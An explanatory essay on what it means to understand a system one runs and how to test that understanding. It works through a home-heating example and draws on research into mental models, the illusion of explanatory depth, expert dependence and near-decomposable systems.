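# Keeping a working understanding of the systems we build and maintain

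## What it means to understand a system you run

People who run a system usually change it too. A homeowner insulates the loft, a programmer adds a feature, or a manager changes who reports to whom. Such a change can improve the system but leave the person who made it knowing less about why it works. Philosophers have written about what understanding is, psychologists about how people picture the machines they use, and engineers about what happens when nobody on a team remembers how a system was meant to work. Most direct measurements of this understanding come from software, because researchers can check what programmers believe about a program against the program itself.

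A working understanding of a system means knowing it well enough to predict what it will do, find a fault, and change it without breaking something else. It depends on what the owner can do, not on how familiar the system feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) credits the philosopher Henk de Regt with the point that a feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding.

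### Two owners of the same house

Take an invented example. A woman runs the heating in her house, and she has worked out that the house loses 200 watts for every degree of difference between inside and outside. To hold a steady temperature the boiler has to replace what the house loses:

heat needed = 200 W × (inside temperature − outside temperature)

So keeping the house at 20 °C takes 200 × 20 = 4,000 watts (4 kW) when it is 0 °C outside, and 200 × 30 = 6,000 watts (6 kW) when it is −10 °C. Her neighbour has an identical house and boiler, but all he knows about his heating is which mark on the thermostat dial felt right last winter.

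In an ordinary winter, nobody could tell the two houses apart. But suppose each boiler can deliver at most 5 kW, enough to keep the house 25 degrees warmer than the air outside. She can work out in October that her house will stay at 20 °C only down to −5 °C outside, and that at −10 °C it will settle at about 15 °C. When a −10 °C night comes, he finds his house cold with the dial at its usual mark. Turning it up does nothing, because the boiler is already at full power.

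The same calculation helps her find faults. If the boiler is putting out a steady 5 kW to hold 20 °C on a night when 4 kW should be enough, either the house is now losing 250 watts per degree or her meter is wrong, and she can look for an open window or wet insulation. The calculation also helps her choose between changes. Insulation that reduced the loss to 150 watts per degree would cut the heat needed at −10 °C to 4.5 kW, which the old boiler can supply, so she wouldn't need a bigger one.

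### Skill and facts

The neighbour is skilled at keeping a house warm, which is what most people want from their heating. He could also learn many facts about the system, such as the boiler's make, the year it was installed and the average temperature in January, and still be unable to say what will happen at −10 °C. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person can know one fact in isolation. They can see that it is raining without knowing why or when it will stop. Understanding involves grasping how one thing depends on another. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, describes a view that goes back at least to Aristotle, in which someone who knows that the coffee spilled comes to understand why by learning the cause.

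Philosophers disagree about whether knowing causes is enough for understanding. Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* treats it as an open question whether understanding also requires some kind of know-how. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* covers accounts based on abilities, or on being able to manipulate a representation, as well as the causal account. Someone who needs to heat a house can leave most of this debate unsettled. But if they can name the cause of every past breakdown and still can't predict what the next alteration will do, they lack a working understanding of their heating system.

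*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) suggests that people can get quite far in using a thing skillfully without a true idea of its mechanism. Kempton interviewed people in Michigan about their heating and compared their accounts with records of thermostat settings from houses in New Jersey. He found two theories of the thermostat. In the feedback theory, which is roughly right, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off, and the furnace runs at a constant rate. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat the furnace gives, like the knob on a gas burner. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared it to a car's gas pedal.

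Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. This is a rough estimate based on close interviews with 12 people, a Welsh survey of 38 houses, and a questionnaire given to 43 students. Two of the people interviewed held the full theory, and at least three more held part of it. Kempton also hypothesized that a valve theory led the New Jersey household to adjust its thermostat almost every waking hour. This is plausible, but he had no interviews from the New Jersey houses. A later British paper, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, found that people had inaccurate pictures of whole heating systems as well as of thermostats.

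The wrong theory works surprisingly well. People who think of the dial as a valve turn it up in colder weather, and in many houses they are right to, because outlying rooms cool down when it is cold outside. They also expect a lower setting to use less fuel, which is true, but because a cooler house loses less heat through its shell. One informant's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, had concluded that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, since the furnace would have to warm every object in the house again by morning. Kempton attributes this mistake to the husband having a sound theory of the thermostat but no theory of heat loss.

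The woman who knows the 200-watt figure can settle the argument. The walls and furniture give up heat as they cool, and the boiler puts the same amount back when it warms them, so the two cancel over the whole cycle. That leaves only the heat lost through the shell. If the house averages 3 degrees cooler over the ten hours until it is back at 20 °C, she saves 200 × 3 × 10 = 6,000 watt-hours of heat, or 6 kWh.

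Kempton concluded that a theory good for designing thermostats may not be a good one for using them. That seems right about use, but he also noticed that a person with the feedback theory can reach the heating engineer's full account by adding to it, whereas a person with the valve theory has to give it up first. Bill, for example, came up with a partial feedback theory when pressed to explain why his parents' furnace came on and off by itself at night. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old ways with the dial. The valve theory had caused him little trouble as a user, but he would have gone wrong if he had relied on it to alter the heating.

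### Gears

The woman's sum and the neighbour's dial mark are both models of a house, and the term "gears-level model" describes the difference between them. A gears-level model has parts that constrain one another, so if you change one part, you can work out what must happen to the others. Valentine (2017), in *Gears in understanding*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, wrote about models "made of Gears", a phrase already in use at CFAR, an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. Others soon called them gears-level models.

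The name comes from a picture of an opaque box with a gear sticking out at each side. If you turn the left-hand gear counterclockwise, you can't tell which way the right-hand one will turn. Then you take the cover off and find a simple row of gears. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so the last gear turns the same way as the first if the row has an odd number of gears, and the other way if it has an even number. If a friend who looked in earlier reported the opposite result, either the friend or your model is wrong, however many other people agree with the friend.

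Valentine's second example is a sum from primary school. To add 25 and 18, you add 5 and 8 to get 13, write down the 3, and carry a 1 to the next column, where 1 + 2 + 1 makes 4, giving 43. A child can do this correctly every time by following the teacher's rule, without knowing that the 1 stands for a ten. That child will get the same marks as one who does know, but won't be able to work the rule out again after forgetting it. The child who knows will see that the ten left over has to be added somewhere, and will arrive at carrying or something equivalent. Valentine offers three rough tests of how tightly the parts of a model constrain one another.

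A model can have gears and still be false. Valentine said explicitly that he was describing a property of maps, whatever the territory is like, and that "Gears-ness is not the same as goodness". In Bill's valve theory, for example, a higher setting means more heat coming in, and the temperature holds steady when the heat coming in equals the heat going out. These connections are consistent with each other, but they describe some other device. Working understanding needs a model that is connected in this way and whose connections closely match those in the system.

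The idea is also less exact than the picture suggests. When a reader asked whether it meant predicting a single outcome, listing every causal step, or knowing where the model came from, Valentine replied that he was confused about it too and didn't have a very precise definition. A later post on the forum, *Is “gears-level” just a synonym for “mechanistic”?*, asked whether people could switch to "mechanistic" if the two meant the same. Someone who disliked the associations of that word suggested "precise causal model" instead. Valentine had been wary of the word "causal" because a child who carries the 1 because the teacher said to also has a causal story about why it works, just a bad one. For a boiler or a gearbox, whose parts physically push on one another, "causal model" would do nearly as well.

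### Black boxes

A black box is something people use through its inputs and outputs, without knowledge of what connects them. The neighbour's heating is a black box to him: dial in, warmth out. Black-box optimisation is improving a result in the same spirit, by trying settings and keeping what scores best without a model of why it does. Wentworth (2019), in *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, retells an experiment in which groups of people had a wheel with sliding weights on it and had to find the positions that would get it down a ramp fastest. Given enough tries they often found the best settings. Their predictions about settings they had not tried barely improved along the way. With a different ramp they might well have had to start again, whereas somebody who had done the mechanics could have put the new slope into the same equations. (Doing the mechanics takes time, and Wentworth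 is mostly concerned with when that time pays for itself.)

People who use these terms disagree about whether the difference is in kind or degree. Valentine saw it as a spectrum from a "random smattering of unconnected facts" to a system of axioms. He gives his mother as an example. He could not say what she is feeling right now, but unlike a stranger, he could make a decent guess at whether she likes history.

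The opposing view is that a model either describes a system's internals or it doesn't. LessWrong's page *Gears-Level* quotes a criterion from Wentworth that suggests this. A model is gears-level if looking inside the system could still prove it wrong, even when it correctly predicts everything the system does outwardly. The neighbour's rule about the dial fails this test, since nothing he might find behind the thermostat's cover would count against it. Bill's theory passes, because the switch behind the cover would refute it.

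The sharp line is hard to defend because every gear is itself a black box at some lower level. People who explain a gearbox by its gears don't go on to explain the metal, so models seem to differ only in how far down they go. Defenders of the line answer that depth doesn't matter, because once you split one box into two connected parts, you can ask what one part will do when the other breaks, however little you know about the insides of either. That is a good answer, but some cases are still hard to place. Somebody might fit an equation to the wheel's times over many slopes and weights without deriving it from mechanics. The equation has no internal parts to check, but it is still far more useful than a list of settings that worked on one ramp.

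I would treat whether a model has any internal parts as a yes-or-no question, separate from how much its owner can do with it, which is a matter of degree.

Working understanding is defined by what the owner can do, so it comes in degrees. A person can have enough of it for one job but not for another.

Someone who runs a system must also decide how much detail to learn about its parts. Wentworth (2020) argues in *Anatomy of a Gear* that a good gear is a part whose effect on everything else can be summarized in a few numbers. Describing the motion of a physical gear's *n* atoms takes 3*n* numbers, but its effect on the next gear depends almost entirely on its speed of rotation. Engineers design resistors to have this property, so that whoever builds the circuit can work with the resistance and ignore the rest. Which summary is sufficient depends on the question. A solid object's position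 and motion are enough to predict where it will go, but they don't help predict the sound it makes when struck. Wentworth's example of a bad gear is a preindustrial smith's iron supply. The iron varies in quality, so the smith must either learn how his suppliers make it or accept uneven results in his own work.

The figure of 200 watts per degree is a gear in this sense. It lumps together the walls, roof, windows and draughts, and the owner doesn't need to separate them to work out whether the boiler can cope with a cold night. She would have to break the figure down to decide whether to spend her money on the roof or the windows. The figure also rises on windy nights, because the draughts get worse.

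A homeowner's normal energy use will change permanently once she starts work on the house. New windows lower it, and an extension raises it. A heat pump with a controller that sets the running times automatically might cut her bills but leave her unable to explain why it came on at three in the morning. Her neighbour, who never knew how his house worked, can make the same improvements without losing any understanding. The question for her is whether she can keep improving the house and still understand how it works.

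## How to test whether you understand it

The woman in the example thinks she understands her heating, and her neighbour, who has rarely had trouble keeping warm, may think the same about his. Asking how confident they are won't show which of them is right, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand a mechanism and often find this out only when they have to use the knowledge.

### Why a feeling of understanding is weak evidence

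In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they can explain how something works until they have to do it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale through examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, including zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They then tried to answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, in two of the studies by about half the typical spread between people's ratings (0.49 standard deviations).

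A question about the mechanism is harder to bluff through than a request for an explanation. In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) repeated the procedure with a zip and a hand-operated air pump, and asked how pulling the pump's handle gets air into the chamber. Someone can write several confident lines explaining a pump without mentioning how the air gets in.

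Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, report that adults judge their knowledge of procedures, narratives and facts far more accurately than their knowledge of how things work. In the 2002 studies the illusion was absent for procedures, such as cooking a dish, and much smaller for capital cities and film plots. Part of the reason is probably that a fact is easy to check in your head. If you try to name the capital of Peru, you notice right away if you can't. It's harder to tell whether an explanation is complete. Someone who knows that a zip's slider pushes the teeth together can feel finished without asking why the teeth stay locked.

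People may also be answering a different question from the one the psychologists mean to ask. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, and an explanation of short-range radio waves wouldn't help. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this idea on 83 students. They told some to rate how deeply they understood the physical workings of each device, and gave the others the original, vaguer instruction. With the more specific wording, the illusion disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zip. So homeowners who say they understand their heating may mean that they know how to work it, and they may well be right about that.

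Other researchers have found the illusion in children and in people's beliefs about public policy, but the effect can be small. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked 240 people online about six of the original devices, including the zip, the sewing machine and the quartz watch. Each person rated their understanding of all six, explained one, and rated all six again. The average rating out of 7 fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the device they had explained, and from 3.99 to 3.45 for the other five.

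In a second experiment, some people copied out a paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining anything. Their ratings fell from 3.56 to 3.37, about half as far as the ratings of people who had explained something. Some of the fall therefore comes from answering the same question twice, and some seems to be a general loss of confidence that has little to do with the device. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, because more people seem to have dropped out of the explaining group than the copying group, and earlier studies usually found no fall in their control groups.

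Given these results, the lower ratings found in 2002 don't prove that trying to explain a zip showed people the gaps in their knowledge of zips, although that is the natural reading and may be correct. If the heating owner feels less sure of herself after trying to explain her boiler, she still has to compare her explanation with the boiler to find out which part was wrong.

Researchers have not agreed on the cause of the illusion either. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found that it was larger for topics people felt they ought to know about, but in their 2024 experiment, in which 255 students rated their understanding of historical events, this feeling had no direct effect on the illusion. They also describe earlier work in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday devices. This is a reason for caution when developers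 rate their knowledge of their own code, or when anyone rates their knowledge of a system they once trained on but have not looked inside since.

### Riding a bicycle and knowing how it works

Self-ratings show what people believe about their knowledge, but a test can measure the knowledge itself, as Lawson did in *The Science of Cycology*. She gave people an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. She then asked them to pick the correct version of each from four pictures. She counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a real bicycle, such as a frame that joins the two wheels, which would make steering impossible.

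Of the first 64 non-cyclists, 44% drew the chain in the wrong place, almost always around both wheels. Poor drawing doesn't explain this, because 36% also chose the wrong picture. Lawson told a second group of 94 to think about what the pedals and chain do and how a bicycle steers before drawing, and 50% still got the chain wrong. Nearly all the people she tested at university open days had learned to ride as children, and about half owned a bicycle.

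Regular cyclists did much better. Only 6% of the 65 Lawson tested drew the chain wrong, so using a bicycle may teach people something about it. But most people who cycle a lot also do basic repairs, and Lawson didn't have enough data to tell whether they had learned from the riding or the repairs. Some of her other figures suggest that riding isn't enough. Among people who rode about once a month or more, 34% of the women misplaced the chain, compared with 1% of the men. Among men who rarely or never rode, 25% got it wrong. Lawson couldn't explain the difference between the sexes, and found no clear difference in similar tests with rowing boats and cranes.

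Lawson also tested 58 non-cyclists with a real bicycle in front of them. They did about as well as the cyclists, and some credited their own memory. "I realised I knew more about bicycles than I thought," one commented. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI systems may similarly make people feel they already know whatever they could easily look up.

Keil has argued that shallow knowledge is efficient, because people can nearly always look at the object when they need to know more. This argument works well for bicycles, whose whole mechanism is visible. It works less well for heating, because the woman could not see how fast her house loses heat by looking at her boiler.

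### Explaining each step

An engineer can test her understanding of a system by explaining it aloud, predicting what a change will do, finding a fault that somebody else has put in, or making a new change and seeing what breaks. These tests are ordered from weakest to strongest, with the weakest being the easiest to pass without understanding the system. The ranking is based on argument, not on an experiment comparing the tests.

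Meyers and colleagues asked their participants to explain how "each step causes the next step in one continuous chain", and that instruction is a good one to copy for the first test. Her account might go like this. The thermostat senses that the room is below 20 °C and switches the boiler on. The boiler heats water, a pump sends the water round the radiators, and the radiators warm the air. Meanwhile heat escapes through the walls, roof and windows at 200 watts for every degree of difference between inside and outside. When the room reaches 20 °C, the thermostat switches the boiler off.

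A listener can then ask her why the room never reaches 20 °C on a night when the boiler runs without stopping. If she understands the system, she will say that the house is losing heat as fast as the boiler can supply it. Her neighbour can say that turning the dial up makes the house warmer, but he will have trouble taking the explanation any further.

This test takes little effort and reveals where someone has no explanation, but it is much worse at revealing wrong explanations. Bill, who compared his thermostat to a gas pedal in Kempton's interviews, had a clear but wrong account of how it worked, and a friend with the same theory would have found nothing to correct.

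The test might also seem unfair to people who know more than they can put into words. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected this too, so they asked some of their students to list objects similar to the device and compare them with it before explaining it. They hoped to bring out knowledge the students already had. But the explanations stayed shallow, and the gap between the students' first and later ratings grew. This is evidence against the students having hidden knowledge of zips and air pumps, but it is weak evidence about an experienced heating engineer, who might explain a boiler badly and still repair it quickly. The later tests would show the engineer's understanding better.

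### Checking whether the model hangs together

Before she touches the heating, she can check whether the parts of her explanation constrain one another. Valentine gives three tests for this in *Gears in understanding*.

The first has two parts. Does the model "pay rent", meaning does it lead you to expect something you could check? And if that expectation turned out to be false, how much else could you work out from the failure? Suppose the house needs 5 kW on a 0 °C night, not the 4 kW her model implies, and the meter is accurate. Then the house must lose 250 watts per degree, and other things she believed are also false. Her 5 kW boiler can keep the house only 20 degrees warmer than the air outside, so it can't hold 20 °C indoors once the temperature outside drops below 0 °C. On a −10 °C night the house will settle at 10 °C, not the 15 °C she expected. When the neighbour's usual dial mark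 leaves him too cold, he learns only that the mark was wrong that night.

Valentine's second test is how incoherent it is to imagine one part of the model being different while the model stays accurate. The homeowner can't coherently imagine her house holding steady at 20 °C on a freezing night while the boiler supplies only 3 kW. The house is losing 4 kW, so it must be cooling or getting the missing kilowatt from another source. But her neighbour can easily imagine a different mark on his dial being the right one.

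Valentine's example is a spinning gyroscope held up at one end. It swings slowly round its support, though most people expect it to drop. This follows from Newton's laws of motion, yet most people can imagine those laws holding and the gyroscope falling. If you can, your model of rotation is missing a part, even if you can recite the laws.

The third test is whether you could work out the value of a part if you forgot it. If she forgot the 200 watts per degree, she could recover it from one steady night by dividing the 4,000 watts supplied by the 20-degree difference. The neighbour could find his dial mark again only by trial and error.

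Valentine thought there were probably other tests, and LessWrong's page on the term warns that these three don't fully define it. Bill could pass all three with his mistaken valve theory. Turning the dial further up would not heat a cold room faster, but he might find that incoherent.

### Predicting the effect of a change

To find out whether her mental model of the house is right, she has to use it to make predictions that could turn out wrong. Before making a change, she writes down what she expects it to do, then compares that with what happens.

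Bill's mistake is easy to catch this way. Suppose she comes home to a house at 15 °C and wants it at 20 °C. If the thermostat worked like a valve, setting it to 25 °C would get the house to 20 °C sooner. She predicts that it won't, because her boiler runs at its full 5 kW whenever the room is well below the setting. She can check by timing one setting on each of two evenings with similar weather. If the higher setting is faster, she is wrong about the thermostat or about how the boiler responds to it.

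A numerical prediction is harder to get right by luck. If she insulates the loft and predicts that the bills will fall, she is very likely to be right whether or not she understands how the house loses heat. If she predicts that the heat loss will fall from 200 to 150 watts per degree, then on a day when it stays at 0 °C outside and 20 °C inside, the house should need 72 kWh of heat instead of the 96 it needed before. If the meter shows 84, the loss has fallen only to 175 watts per degree, half the drop she predicted, and she has a reason to check the loft for a patch the installers missed. If she hadn't written the number down first, she would probably have been pleased with the lower reading and not checked.

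Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends much the same thing to scientists. He argues that formal models and preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and methods before seeing the results, are well suited to exposing such illusions. Her equation is a very small formal model, and her note on the kitchen table serves as a preregistration.

People can pass this test out of habit. The neighbour can usually predict from last winter which dial setting will feel right tonight, without knowing why. People can also be right for the wrong reason, like the householders in Kempton's study who expected a lower setting to save fuel because they thought of the dial as a valve. She can reduce both problems by choosing a change that she has never made before and for which a rival theory would lead to a different prediction.

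### Finding a fault that someone else has put in

When an engineer tests her understanding by predicting the effect of a change, she will tend to choose a change she feels comfortable with. A friend can prevent this by setting up a fault while she is out. She then has to reason from the symptom back to one of several possible causes. Experimenters also use fault-finding to measure how well programmers understand a piece of code.

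Suppose it is 5 °C outside when she gets home, and the rooms have settled at 16 °C although the thermostat is set to 20 °C. She might suspect that the boiler is too weak, that the house is losing more heat than usual, or that something is switching the boiler off too early. The boiler isn't too weak, because keeping the house at 20 °C would take 200 × 15 = 3,000 watts, which is well within what it can deliver, and it keeps cutting out. The meter shows an average of 2,200 watts. Divided by the 11 degrees between inside and outside, that gives 200 watts per degree, so the house is losing heat at its normal rate and she needn't look for an open window. Something must be switching the boiler off too early, so she checks the thermostat. It is working correctly, but her friend has put a lit lamp right underneath it, which has warmed the air there to 20 °C.

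(The friend should stick to faults that are harmless and easy to undo. Nobody should plant one in the gas supply or the wiring.)

The neighbour might find the lamp too, if he happened to walk past it. Someone can also fix the heating without understanding the mechanism, by working through a list of usual causes memorised from past breakdowns or by replacing parts until it works. You learn more from the order in which a person checks things than from whether they find the fault, so it helps if they say before each check what they expect to see and which causes the result would rule out. Even then, a single fault tests only one part of the system. Finding the lamp this way shows that she understands the thermostat and the heat balance, but she might know nothing about the pump.

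### Making a new change and seeing what breaks

The last test is to alter the system in a way nobody has tried on it before, after writing down what should change and what should stay the same. It is the hardest to pass because the alteration may affect the house in ways that neither she nor a friend thought to ask about.

Suppose she seals the draughts around her windows and floorboards. She predicts that the heat loss will fall from 200 to 170 watts per degree, so the house will need 3.4 kW on a freezing night instead of 4 kW. The meter readings match her prediction, but three weeks later black mould appears in the bathroom. The draughts had been carrying damp air out of the house as well as warm air, and her model left out moisture. Even if she had explained every step of the heating aloud, passed Valentine's tests, predicted the saving to the watt and found the lamp, the mould would still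 have surprised her. She had less working understanding of the house than the earlier tests suggested.

If nothing breaks, that is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. She may have been lucky, or the damage may appear after she has stopped checking. If she seals draughts in May, for example, damp may not appear until January. Someone who keeps adjusting a change until the complaints stop has also shown persistence more than understanding, so the written list matters as much here as it did for the predictions.

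This test can also cause damage, so it is better to start with a version she can reverse. If she had put removable tape over the gaps for a few cold weeks, she would have seen the condensation on the bathroom window before she bought any sealant.

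## Choosing what to understand and what to leave to others

The homeowner would need several weekends to test her knowledge of the heating this thoroughly, and she also depends on a car, a phone, a fridge and a water treatment works. She can't learn how all of these work, so she has to pick a few and leave the rest to people who know them better.

### The case for relying on specialists

Specialists use what they learn on many jobs, so they need less study per job. Suppose it takes ten hours to learn how a certain boiler works. That is two minutes of study per repair for an engineer who repairs 300 of them, and an hour per repair for a homeowner who repairs her own boiler ten times. The engineer is also more likely to have seen a rare fault before.

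People relied on one another's knowledge long before there were boilers. *The cultural evolution of technology* describes a hypothetical instruction manual for the technology of the central Inuit, who hunted seals from kayaks and caribou with bows. The manual would run to hundreds of pages, and a competent adult would also need volumes of similar length on natural history and social rules, together more than almost anyone could work out alone.

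Relying on specialists poses a philosophical problem because it means believing things without having the evidence for them. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that such beliefs can be rational. One of his examples was his own belief that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He argued that if an expert has good reasons to believe something, and a layman has good reasons to think that the expert does, then the layman has good reasons to believe it too. Hardwig thought this holds even when the layman couldn't carry out the expert's inquiry, judge its quality or follow the reasoning. Otherwise, he pointed out, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each of them would hold a smaller share of the relevant evidence.

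He also argued that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself. A patient who reads up a little and then makes his own diagnosis is relying on a worse judge than his doctor. The patient can raise objections, but only someone with the doctor's training can tell whether they are any good.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years making equipment and perhaps 50 more collecting data. One group of 40 people spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. None could have made the changes to physical theory that the result might require, and neither they nor the theorists could have built the equipment. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for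 it, or the group knows it and no single member does.

Hardwig also claimed that a layman's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues that good reasons for trust do count as evidence. The homeowner doesn't need to settle this, since on either view she should believe an engineer she has good reason to trust when he tells her that the pump has failed. Her harder problem is finding such an engineer. Hardwig admitted that a layman's questions will expose only the more obvious quacks, and that asking other experts about the first one only makes the layman depend on them too. He accepted that people may withhold trust from an expert who is lying, has an interest in the answer or is covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, he thought, a layman must suspend belief or choose on grounds that aren't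 rational.

This is a strong argument about what to believe, but working understanding is an ability. Someone can have good reason to believe that the pump has failed and still not know how to get it running again at midnight. Hardwig said that he could choose where to be independent, as long as he didn't try to be independent everywhere.

### Parts that can stay closed

Some parts of a system are much safer than others to leave to someone else. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) introduces the reason with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each makes watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and makes the watch from ten of the larger ones. When he is interrupted, he loses only the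 subassembly he is working on.

With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long over a watch. A set of questions on the paper from MIT credits Nancy Lynch with noticing that the calculation is wrong, though only by a factor of two. If the chance of interruption is *p*, the average number of parts a watchmaker must fit to get *n* in a row without interruption is

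((1 − p)^−n − 1) / p

For Tempus's 1,000 parts, that comes to about 2.3 million. For Hora, it is about 10.6 per subassembly, or roughly 1,170 for the 111 subassemblies in a watch. Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon's shortcut assumed that each of Hora's attempts at a subassembly took five parts' worth of work, although a finished one takes at least ten.

Either figure supports Simon's point that complex things form much faster from parts that hold together on their own. Such systems are often also "nearly decomposable", Simon's term for systems in which the pieces inside each part affect one another strongly but the parts affect one another only weakly. His example is a building with perfect outside insulation, well-insulated walls between rooms, and flimsy partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, those in the same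 room will be at nearly the same temperature after a few hours, but the differences between rooms will take days to even out. Once the temperature is nearly even within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the temperature throughout the building.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rooms each contain two equal cubicles. The partition inside each room lets through 100 watts per degree of difference, and the wall between the rooms lets through 2. The temperature difference between the rooms then shrinks 100 times more slowly than the difference between the cubicles in either room. If the difference between the cubicles halves in an hour, the difference between the rooms takes about four days to halve. Ando and Simon (1961) showed mathematically in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* that, in general, a nearly decomposable system behaves like a set of independent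 subsystems combined with one overall system that has a single variable for each subsystem.

The homeowner can usually treat her boiler as a box that delivers up to 5 kW, because the valves and flame inside it settle within minutes at most, while the house takes hours to respond.

The weak point is that the parts of these systems are only nearly independent. Simon accepted that very few of the systems one could imagine are nearly decomposable, though he thought many natural ones are. He suggested that the world may look this way partly because people fail to notice or understand whatever doesn't fit. He found an exception in the economy, where consumption is strongly tied to most other sectors. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of the paper, called Simon's assumption "a little optimistic", because the connections that cut across a system's parts are nonlinear and their effects are hard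 to predict.

Air connects many parts of a house, so sealing the draughts could lead to mould in the bathroom. Some boilers also need the air from those draughts to burn safely. This suggests learning about whatever connects many parts before studying the inside of a part that affects the rest in only one or two ways.

### When hidden detail comes through

Programmers constantly depend on closed parts. An "abstraction", in their terms, is a simplified description that lets them use something without dealing with what lies underneath. *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Spolsky, 2002) states that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky," meaning that the hidden detail sometimes comes through anyway.

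His first example is how data crosses the internet. The basic delivery method, IP, can lose pieces of a message or deliver them out of order. TCP works on top of IP, checking what has arrived and resending missing pieces, so that an email arrives intact. People who send email can forget about IP until the network cable is cut, because TCP can't fix that by resending.

A less obvious leak involves files on another computer that a program treats as local. Suppose an administrator keeps users' home folders on a remote machine, and some users have a file there containing their email forwarding address. If mail arrives while that machine is down, the mail program can't find the file and doesn't forward the message. Spolsky reported that a few messages went missing this way. Someone who thought the folders were local would have looked for the fault in the mail program.

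He concluded that "the abstractions save us time working, but they don't save us time learning." He thought programmers could do a lot quickly with the new tools, then lose two weeks to one problem the tools had hidden.

*All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* argues that the law is too dogmatic. Code for arithmetic on very large numbers, for example, behaves the same however the machine multiplies small ones. It also argues that without abstractions every piece of a program would depend on every other, and nobody could maintain it. That is hard to dispute, and Spolsky himself said that abstractions let programmers handle new kinds of complexity. His advice to learn what lies beneath them also needs a stopping point. Beneath the network protocols are electronics and then physics, and he didn't ask programmers to learn those.

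*Abstractions and implicit preconditions* (2020) explains that an abstraction holds only under certain conditions, which the people who use it don't always know. They can often learn these conditions without learning the mechanism. The administrator could have avoided much of the confusion by knowing that remote files vanish when the remote machine goes down. The homeowner could write on a card that her boiler gives 5 kW only while it has gas, electricity and enough water pressure, and check all three before she calls anyone.

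### Dignity and control

Some writers want people to understand their tools for reasons of dignity and control, which have little to do with repair bills. They think life is poorer among things you can't understand or mend, even when everything works. They also think people who can't understand or mend their things end up at the mercy of manufacturers and professionals. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other.

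As summarised on the LessWrong wiki, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008) is almost entirely about dignity and enjoyment. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and wove their own baskets, whereas modern people use many tools they don't understand and couldn't make. Yudkowsky accepts that civilisation now needs specialists, but suggests that people with power to spare could one day treat life as a way of gaining new strengths of their own. One reader of the summary asked whether you would rather have to make your own tools or buy perfect ones and concentrate on your life. Another objected that our ancestors divided their labour too.

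These objections weaken the picture of self-reliant ancestors more than they weaken the claim about dignity. If the homeowner enjoys learning about boilers, the ten hours are no burden to her. But she can't judge from her enjoyment whether learning about the boiler or the car would make her safer.

Matthew Crawford, a political philosopher who opened a motorcycle repair shop, argued in *Shop Class as Soulcraft* (2009) that manual work is satisfying and demands real thought. He also complained that owners were losing control over their machines. For instance, manufacturers sold cars with no dipstick, so owners could no longer check the oil themselves.

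In one of his repair stories, a mechanic who wants to check the starter clutch on a 1970s Honda may have to drill out ten corroded screws and risk damaging the engine case. The factory manual recommends eliminating possible causes systematically, but it doesn't account for that risk, as a good mechanic would. The story defends the mechanic's intelligence, but it also gives an owner who has only the manual a reason to hire a mechanic.

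The social critic Ivan Illich was more concerned with control. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he praised tools that people can easily use for their own purposes. He counted the telephone among them because callers can say what they like to whomever they choose. Few callers know how a telephone exchange works, so even on Illich's account, people can control something in the sense that matters to them without understanding how it works. He worried more about people losing the alternatives, as when a city grows around the car until nobody can get about on foot.

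Knowledge is therefore only one source of control. An owner who understands her heat pump perfectly has little control if the maker has locked its software, while her neighbour, who knows nothing about his boiler, has plenty if five competing engineers work nearby. (Whether a whole society can control a technology by relying on its experts is a harder matter.)

### Understanding as an investment

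Wentworth makes the most useful argument for someone deciding where to spend ten hours. In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, he treats a gears-level model as something that takes effort to build once and can then be used many times. Most people solve a maze by trying paths and backing out of dead ends. Someone could instead look for a chain of walls with a single gap in it. The shortest route between any two points on opposite sides of the chain must pass through that gap. Finding the chain may take as long as solving the maze, so it doesn't help with a single journey, but it shortens every later search, whatever the start and finish.

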